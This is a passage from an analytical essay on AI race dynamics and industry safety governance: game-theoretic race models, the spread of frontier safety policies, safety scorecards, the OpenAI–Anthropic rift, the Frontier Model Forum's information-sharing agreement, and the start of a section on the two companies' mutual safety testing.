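In April 2020 Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2019 paper, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. By then many AI companies had adopted ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether they followed them. Brundage and his co-authors wanted developers to make claims specific enough for other people to check. For example, someone could compare a company's statement that it used no more than a certain amount of computing power on a project with records from its machines, whereas a promise to develop AI responsibly is hard to test.

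"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) proposed ten ways to make developers' claims easier to check. Some were institutional, such as independent audits, "red teams" that try to make a system misbehave, payments to people who discover safety problems, and the sharing of information about accidents. Others involved software, including logs of how developers built a system and better methods for understanding its decisions. The hardware proposals included more precise measurement of computing power and more computing power for academics, who could then test companies' claims themselves.

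In the two-company game, checks like these raise p if they find that a company has kept its word. They also make it harder to break a norm secretly, which lowers T if discovery has consequences. Brundage and his co-authors left those consequences largely open. They did not settle who would audit the companies or who would pay, and suggested a task force to study both questions. They also did not specify how safe a system had to be, so an auditor could confirm that a company had carried out the tests it described even if those tests were too weak. In 2026 the leading companies again faced the question of who checks them, this time over embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access to a company much like an employee's.

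### When companies can watch and respond

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others, whereas real companies watch one another for years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and found that profit-seeking companies may restrain themselves without a law or formal agreement.

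In this model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow at the rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at the rate β as its rival's does. The companies can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge.

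The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing, and racing regardless of the circumstances is not an equilibrium. Between the two values, either pacing or racing can last. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard rate of 0.9, the companies are in an assurance game, so trust matters. Below 0.5, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and trust makes no difference.

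Pacing also has to start early enough. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about a rival's capability can make the race safer. Because companies often have better AI models in-house than the ones they sell, Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before a rival can see a new one. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can last only if the delay is short, because a long one lets a company build a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, teams could not respond to each other, so knowing a rival's position gave a team a reason to take risks but no way to deter the rival.

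*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, deals with trust more directly. It assumes that a company cannot restart once it has stopped, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each company fears that the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. If trust is low, neither company ever stops, and disaster is certain. If trust is intermediate, two rational companies may stop together immediately or may never stop. If trust is high, each is willing to stop first when the other seems likely to hold out. The probability that two rational companies race forever then has an upper limit, which falls quickly as trust rises. When the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level at which high trust begins, the limit is 1/4.

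Faster news about a rival's stop helps a company that stops first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. But it can ruin a plan to stop at the same time, because each company is tempted to carry on briefly and check that the other has really stopped. In one example, each company thinks its rival is only about 8% likely to be rational. They can stop together if news is slow, but not if it is somewhat faster. News then has to become about four times faster still before cooperation is possible again. These numbers are illustrative, but partial transparency could be worse than very little.

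### More competitors and one-sided restraint

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled companies that each divide their resources between speed and safety. As in most versions of the 2013 model, more competitors make the race more dangerous, because each company puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. For the same reason, a shared downside does less to deter racing in the two-company game.

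In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to keep up. A company that could convincingly commit to caution would lead its rivals to slow down as well. Restricting computing power does not always help, because when there are few companies, extra resources can let them spend more on safety.

How far rivals would follow a cautious company is disputed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals only partly match a company's slowdown, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. The paper simulates the period between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, three racing companies take 18 months to get from one to the other. Under a common limit on the computing power they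 use for research, they take 69 months, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If they keep racing but each must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the probability is still about 54%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the simulation is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what will happen. It separates two reasons for racing: each company wants the commercial prize, and each ignores part of the danger that its speed creates for the others. The prize accounts for roughly 65% of the extra risk from racing, or 44% if a full-speed race carries only a 25% risk of catastrophe.

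Gan also finds that if every company published its technical findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. In the 2013 model, companies learn how close their rivals are, but in Gan's model they also receive their rivals' knowledge. In practice, companies publish late and keep some results private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

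Some of this work also applies to countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W represents enmity. A country has less reason to accept extra danger to win when W is smaller, and self-interest could lead both sides to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Equilibrium models assume that people calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development, much like the weak teams that gamble in the 2013 model. But the data did not support the planned comparison between levels of risk, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. The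 experiment therefore gives little evidence that greater danger will make competitors more careful. Volunteers in a simple game may also behave differently from executives with boards and investors.

### Do the assumptions fit the industry?

AI development has so far not matched the 2013 model, in which one winner takes everything that matters. Several companies sell advanced models at the same time, and by Amodei's account the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. In 2019, Askell and colleagues already doubted that the race would end. They thought companies might keep competing to stay ahead, so that those that lost one round could compete in the next and retaliate against a rival that cheated.

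*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that a race can still be dangerous when it has no finish line and the companies may race forever. The single-winner assumption could also become more realistic if AI takes over much of AI research. In Gan's simulation, research speeds up so much that the second half of the progress takes about 3 of the 18 months. A lead of a few months would then be worth far more than it is now, and companies would be more tempted to break a norm.

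Safety work does not always slow development. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The company had an interest in believing this, since it justified building such models. But the claim is plausible, because researchers cannot study a problem in a model that does not exist yet. Some safety work also improves the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions reliably, so a company may work on this even if its rivals don't.

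The argument about races needs to assume only that safety work adds less to a company's speed than spending the same money elsewhere would. As Askell and colleagues point out, competition will then squeeze out safety work even if it does add some speed. This assumption fits outside testing, which can delay a release directly, better than the bioweapon classifiers, which seem to have become much cheaper.

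In Gan's simulation, slowing down helps because researchers use the extra months to learn how to make AI safe. If they learned nothing, a slower race could leave people exposed to dangerous systems for longer. Many models take the speed of this learning as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does this and also assumes two identical competitors, and it lists both simplifications among its limitations. Real companies influence how fast they learn by deciding how much to spend on safety research and whether to share the results. A discovery that one company publishes can make a safety norm easier for all the others to keep.

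## The race to the top: how safety policies spread between companies, 2021 to 2025

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. They planned to build some of the most advanced AI models and to change how their competitors behaved by doing it carefully. The best test of that plan is frontier safety policies, the published rules in which a company links its models' abilities to the safeguards they must have. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by March 2025 eleven other companies had one. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic caused this and whether the policies made those companies safe enough.

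### Anthropic's theory of influence

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes how one careful company could make its whole industry safer. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its practices attract good recruits, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. Its detailed reports on AI's risks help the public oversee all the companies. Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean this process, not a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

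Publishing a technique makes a norm cheaper for rivals to keep, though it puts little pressure on them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic funded a team for about four years while the work had no commercial value. It published all of the work, so rivals could use the results without paying for the research.

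The pressure comes mainly from recruits who tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions that nobody coordinates, which he thinks is why people underestimate it. The effect is hard to see and therefore hard to confirm, and he refers to the practice only as "X", without naming a company that copied one of Anthropic's practices.

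Amodei thinks a company can have this effect without leading the field, but that leading strengthens the effect and also speeds up everyone's progress. He calls this "a real tension" and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. For example, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. The race started anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

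### From one policy to twelve

The idea of a frontier safety policy came from outside the companies. Amodei (2023) credits it to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*. The center's evaluation team became METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR helped Anthropic develop its policy and published a broader proposal of its own later in the month that policy came out, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

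Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Models in 2023 were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 once it could substantially help someone trying to cause a catastrophe with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then need security that could stop anyone but a state from stealing the model, and the released version would have to withhold the dangerous information even from expert testers. Until those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would not release the model or train a more powerful one.

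Amodei spent 10 to 20% of his time for three months writing the policy, and one of his co-founders spent half their time on it. Companies that wrote policies later had a worked example to start from.

| Date | What happened | Nearest government summit on AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | UK, November 2023 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | UK, the month before |
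| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Seoul, a few days later |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 publish policies | Paris, the same month |

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, promising to adopt a practice that only three had followed before. They agreed to test their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and no one could penalise a company for ignoring them.

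Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them have published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that "within a few months" the other companies "all followed suit". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, but Meta and xAI took 17. By then, the leading developers had released more than one new generation of models.

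### What the policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies as they stood in December 2025. The main points for five of the developers are below.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
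| Conditions for halting a release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A schedule for testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All twelve companies promise safeguards for the models they release, some form of accountability, and regular updates to the policy. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to tests that bring out a model's full abilities, although the rest of a policy depends on these tests. If a tester gives up too early and misses a dangerous ability, the company will classify the model as below the threshold and won't apply the stricter safeguards.

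A "yes" in the table can also cover very different policies. OpenAI requires extra safeguards if a model gives a novice meaningfully more help towards a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If several rival models already give novices that help, a new model that gives the same amount would still cross OpenAI's threshold, because the 2021 baseline doesn't move. It arguably would not cross Meta's, because the attacker could use a rival's model instead.

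*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

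Their most useful figure for judging the race to the top is the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. If companies reliably copied one another's best practices, their scores would be close to the ceiling. Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying its competitors.

The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The ceiling there was 75% and the median 20%. Companies had examples to follow, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades. Yet only Anthropic described something close to an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett,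 who argues that companies need such audits because pausing development is expensive, which gives them a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Companies seem to have copied the outline of a safety policy more readily than the parts that would let somebody overrule management.

### Why companies published them

Anthropic (2026) counts the spread of these policies as a success for its strategy. It says that its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that ideas from these policies later shaped law in California, New York and the EU. Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that the similarity does not prove Anthropic's policy led to the others, because the companies faced the same pressure from regulators.

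The dates support Dubach for most of the twelve. Wildeford wrote *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* from the Paris summit, as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published their frameworks. These companies had promised in Seoul to have one by then, though not all signatories kept the promise. Pressure from recruits is unlikely to have peaked at all five companies in the same few weeks.

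Governments were also involved early on. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The UK government then asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit that November. Meta responded with an overview of its existing policies, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites. But Meta did not publish a frontier safety policy with thresholds until about 15 months later, which suggests that a general government request was not enough to produce one. The Seoul commitments were more specific and had a deadline.

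Imitation and recruitment better explain the policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies published a detailed policy before anyone had signed the Seoul commitments, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes. They also compete with Anthropic for researchers, so Amodei's theory would predict that they would respond quickest. Still, employees at all three companies shared many worries about AI, and METR's proposal was public, so OpenAI might have written something similar without Anthropic, perhaps later. Anthropic did show that a company could adopt such a policy and continue to compete, which made it harder for others to call the idea impractical.

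Legal duties came too late to explain the first versions of these policies. METR counted twelve policies in March 2025. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that July, and California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September. The EU had passed its AI Act in 2024, so companies could see the European rules coming and may have been somewhat influenced by them in advance. But the number of published policies was still twelve in December 2025.

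Law has probably mattered more for later versions of the safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies that sign the EU's code must give one to the EU's AI Office. By mid-2026, with deadlines approaching, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions.

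Company safety policies also influenced lawmakers. In 2023 Amodei called such policies a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for rules around the world. This influence may be the strongest evidence for the race to the top, since a law can apply to companies that don't care about Anthropic's example. But SB 53 largely holds each company to its own framework. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a company that makes vague promises is less likely to break them.

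### What spread without a government request

The bioweapon classifiers are a better test of imitation, because no one at a summit had asked for them. Anthropic built them to meet its own level 3 standard and switched them on in May 2025. It reports that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. But those companies had their own reasons. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had found that its deep research system, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Developers whose models begin to pose the same danger at about the same time may independently choose the same remedy.

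Interpretability research has also spread widely. Companies need little persuasion to adopt a rival's work because it is easy to borrow and can help them understand their own products.

Other practices have barely spread. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after employees had been using the model widely for some time.

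Human uplift trials seem to have become less common. These trials compare how far volunteers with access to a model get with a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, against volunteers without it. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. By mid-2026, none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute examined. Part of the problem is that the trials are slow. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

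This also undermined another part of Anthropic's plan. The company had hoped that evidence that one of its models had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer say that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution and had, in its own words, a "weak external case" for asking anyone else to do the same.

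### What scorecards say about practice

A race to the top depends on an audience that can tell good practice from bad, and scorecards are meant to help with this. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes its index to put reputational pressure on companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The grades below are for the five developers compared earlier and Alibaba Cloud, which has no published safety policy.

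| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | D- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | C- |
| Plans for existential risk | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D- |

The safety policy grades are based on what companies have written, and the risk assessment grades on the tests they ran. The two are fairly well correlated, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead on both. The current harms grade covers models' scores on safety benchmarks, companies' handling of incidents and their military work. Alibaba, which has no safety policy, scored higher on it than Meta and xAI, which both have one. That comparison is a little unfair to the policies, since they deal mainly with catastrophes and not with harms like the sexualised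 images of real people that reviewers held against xAI. But it is a reason not to treat a published policy as a sign of a safe product.

The grades don't show the industry improving, either. Eight of the companies also appeared in the previous edition, in December 2025. Since then, Meta's overall grade rose, those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. Part of the change may come from the index itself, which added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers also marked companies down for weakening earlier promises to pause.

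The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. Testing the models avoids that problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal, while still answering harmless ones. The next day, Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. The leading models differed widely, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Three years after the first safety policy, competition had not brought the industry's products to a common standard.

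Behavioural tests can show that a model refuses a request, but not whether its developer would delay a release, protect the model from theft or listen to an employee who raised a safety concern.

### The adoption problem

Pressure to improve can make many developers safer without making all of them safe enough. This adoption problem is the main objection to relying on a race to the top.

If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. If four of them follow a good example and cut their own risk to 1% while the fifth changes nothing, the total falls to about 9%. That is a great improvement, but most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer. Even if the other four became perfectly safe, the total would still be 5%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the total cannot fall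 below the fifth developer's own risk.

Concern for reputation may have the least effect on the developers that most need to change. A recruit who cares a lot about safety would probably never have joined a company that dismisses the subject, so that company loses nothing when the recruit chooses Anthropic. Customers may prefer a cheaper model or one they can download. The Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a safety framework, and that their ratings in its index largely reflected Chinese regulation. Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, had not published one either and came last in the index.

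Unsafe behavior can spread between companies in the same way as good safety practices. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, volunteers based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, so one player's unsafe move could prompt the other to make one too. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, similarly writes that developers have broken voluntary commitments and undercut one another on safety to release products sooner. He proposes a legal minimum, like the one New York already has for cybersecurity.

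Supporters of the race to the top can accept most of this. Anthropic has asked for regulation since 2023, and Amodei has presented the race as a way to reduce the risk, not as a sufficient solution. The two approaches also help each other, because lawmakers find it easier to require what several companies already do. The disagreement is about whether the law will come in time. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that government action had been slow and that safety had yet to gain much traction at the US federal level. If the danger arrives before the law does, the industry will have to depend on voluntary practice to deal with it.

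### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

A harsher criticism is that Anthropic helped to create the problem it wants to solve. At OpenAI, Amodei and several future co-founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT. They were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Critics argue that publishing this work showed every other company how to advance faster. Amodei and his co-founders then started another competitor, which needed ever larger models and investments to stay at the front. Dubach calls Anthropic one of the most aggressive companies in scaling up its models, and notes that investors valued it at $380 billion within five years. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at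 the risk of permanently losing control of it.

Amodei replies that the risk is lower than it would have been if Anthropic did not exist. Anthropic's defenders add that others would soon have discovered the scaling laws, and that much of the money and talent would otherwise have gone to companies that cared less about safety. The critics doubt that progress was so inevitable. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, but did not invest in them urgently until ChatGPT appeared.

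There is no second AI industry without Anthropic to compare with this one, so neither side can prove its case. The race models suggest that the burden of proof falls on the claim that Anthropic reduced the total risk, because in most versions of the 2013 model an extra competitor makes the others less careful. Anthropic's influence on safety would have to outweigh both that effect and any speedup it caused in AI progress. The evidence of influence is strongest for safety policies at two rivals, classifiers at some companies, and laws that require companies to publish frameworks. These are real achievements, but a few months of faster progress could plausibly cancel them out.

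Another reply is that other companies also push standards up. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has publicly criticised Anthropic for relying on weak evidence when it judged that a model was not yet dangerously good at AI research. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic sometimes follows its rivals' good ideas, and in the 2026 index OpenAI overtook Anthropic in risk assessment because it used a wider range of tests and more varied outside testers. Rivals have the expertise to spot a weak test and a commercial reason to point it out. However, this defence of the race to the top weakens the case for Anthropic's own part in it. If OpenAI can also raise standards, the industry has less need of a safety-minded company that speeds up the field by staying at the front.

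## Trust and distrust between the leading companies, 2020 to March 2026

Joint action on safety requires more trust between companies than a race to the top does. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (June 2026), an interviewer asked Amodei how AI companies could be expected to cooperate on risks to human survival when he and Altman had not even held hands for a group photo at a summit in India. Amodei replied that he trusts some companies outside Anthropic and not others. He wants the trustworthy companies to put the others in a position where they "kind of have to adopt the same standards". He thinks this can work once most of the industry is doing the right thing.

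The plan requires companies to know which rivals deserve trust, and Amodei did not name any. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders once worked together.

### The split at OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. The fullest account of the split is a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. It draws on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and with people close to their leaders.

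An early quarrel over cooperation began in autumn 2017, when a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, could coordinate the AI companies and later connect them with the US government. The eventual aim was something like an international regime for advanced AI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, saw this as a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

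Other quarrels were about whether Altman's word could be trusted. In 2018 Dario Amodei agreed to stay after Altman promised him that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the same two men that they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei felt that the promises conflicted, though they did not strictly contradict each other. Later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and told them that another executive was his source. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it.

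The account also describes less lofty motives. Amodei felt that he got too little credit for his work, and he fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei said that he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies try to improve the world by selling useful products, and "public-good" companies do safety research and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Within about five years, Anthropic was lining up banks and trying to go public before OpenAI. A rival could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had kept to those proportions.

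Amodei has publicly explained his departure from OpenAI as a matter of honesty. In a 2025 podcast interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said that a company's top leaders decide how to govern it, which safety studies to run and how to release models. He argued that an employee working for someone whose motivations "are not sincere" therefore contributes to something bad, however good the employee's own work is. He told Bloomberg that he left because he could not trust that the leaders' values were what they claimed. Disagreements about safety had not been enough to make him leave, he said, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too.

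This is a doubt about intentions, which is the hardest kind to remove by testing models. In the earlier illustration, company A thought it 90% likely that B was sincere, and its overall trust in B was about 0.65. If A instead thought this only 20% likely and kept its other estimates, its trust would fall to about 0.14. Proof that B was highly competent and would never give in to commercial pressure would raise it only to 0.2, far below the threshold of 2/3.

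Other companies should be careful about adopting Amodei's judgement, because he competes with the people he is judging. The distrust was also mutual. Brockman remembered a 2016 argument in which Amodei said that, on sensitive matters such as the speed of AI progress, it would be better to tell the government before the public. Brockman came away believing that Amodei did not want the public to know what was happening, and he later saw this as a core difference between their companies.

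### The board's dismissal of Altman

Three years after the split, OpenAI's own board also said it could not rely on what Altman told it. It removed him as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the directors in doing their job (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no examples and did not mention a dispute about safety.

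Sutskever and three independent directors, who held no shares in the company, made the decision. They knew more about the company than an outside critic would and had less to gain than a competitor. Their complaint is therefore better evidence about Altman's candour than Amodei's is, but they gave no examples, so outsiders could not check it.

The decision lasted five days. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, Altman returned, and three of the four directors left the board. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that a law firm's review had found the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety.

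The episode mattered to rivals mainly as evidence of whether OpenAI could keep its promises. The company's Charter, including its offer to stop competing with a safer project that was close to success, depended on a nonprofit board that could overrule the executives. The board used its strongest power and failed, so competitors had less reason to trust any later promise that relied on the board to restrain the chief executive.

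OpenAI's employees used their great power over the company to restore the chief executive whom the directors had removed, which also complicates the idea that employees push companies towards safety. They may have had good reasons, since the board had told them so little.

Some of the employees who cared most about safety left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, moved to Anthropic in mid-2024. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his complaint that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint suggests that commercial pressure was weakening the company's commitments, whatever its leaders intended.

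### What the Frontier Model Forum lets companies share

While their leaders quarrelled, the companies set up a modest channel for cooperation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that launched in July 2023. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

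In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information about dangers from advanced AI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information.

| Category | Examples of what members may share |
|---|---|
| Flaws in models | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards; tampering with training data |
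| Threats to models | Who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and by what route |
| Dangerous capabilities | A model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or to act on its own |

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The forum has not published the agreement, and in its announcements it mentions no duty to look for flaws, report them or fix those other members report, and no penalty for staying silent. A member could comply with the agreement and still release a model without testing it.

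In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols through the forum. The forum had also used this material to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. It did not publish how many reports members had shared or describe a flaw that a company had fixed because of one, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the exchange achieves.

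Cooperation of this kind needs little trust because a company that warns others about a new jailbreak gives away little that would win them customers, and it benefits if they do the same. Information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive because it can show rivals how advanced a company's AI is. In the 2013 race model, knowing this can lead close competitors to take more risks. A voluntary agreement lets each company withhold this information.

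Legal worries also limit what companies share. The Frontier Model Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but its May 2026 brief still called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The forum also plans a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

The exchange mostly helps with competence, since a well-meaning company can correct a mistake it would otherwise have missed. It is less useful for judging intentions, because a member that never reports anything might be hiding problems or might not have found any. The nuclear operators' institute dealt with this by sending inspectors into plants and showing the results to other chief executives, which the forum does not do.

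### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering.

All of these models were already on sale. OpenAI used Claude through the API, the connection that lets outside developers build on a model. Both companies switched off some safeguards around their models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

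The table combines OpenAI's results with those in an online summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

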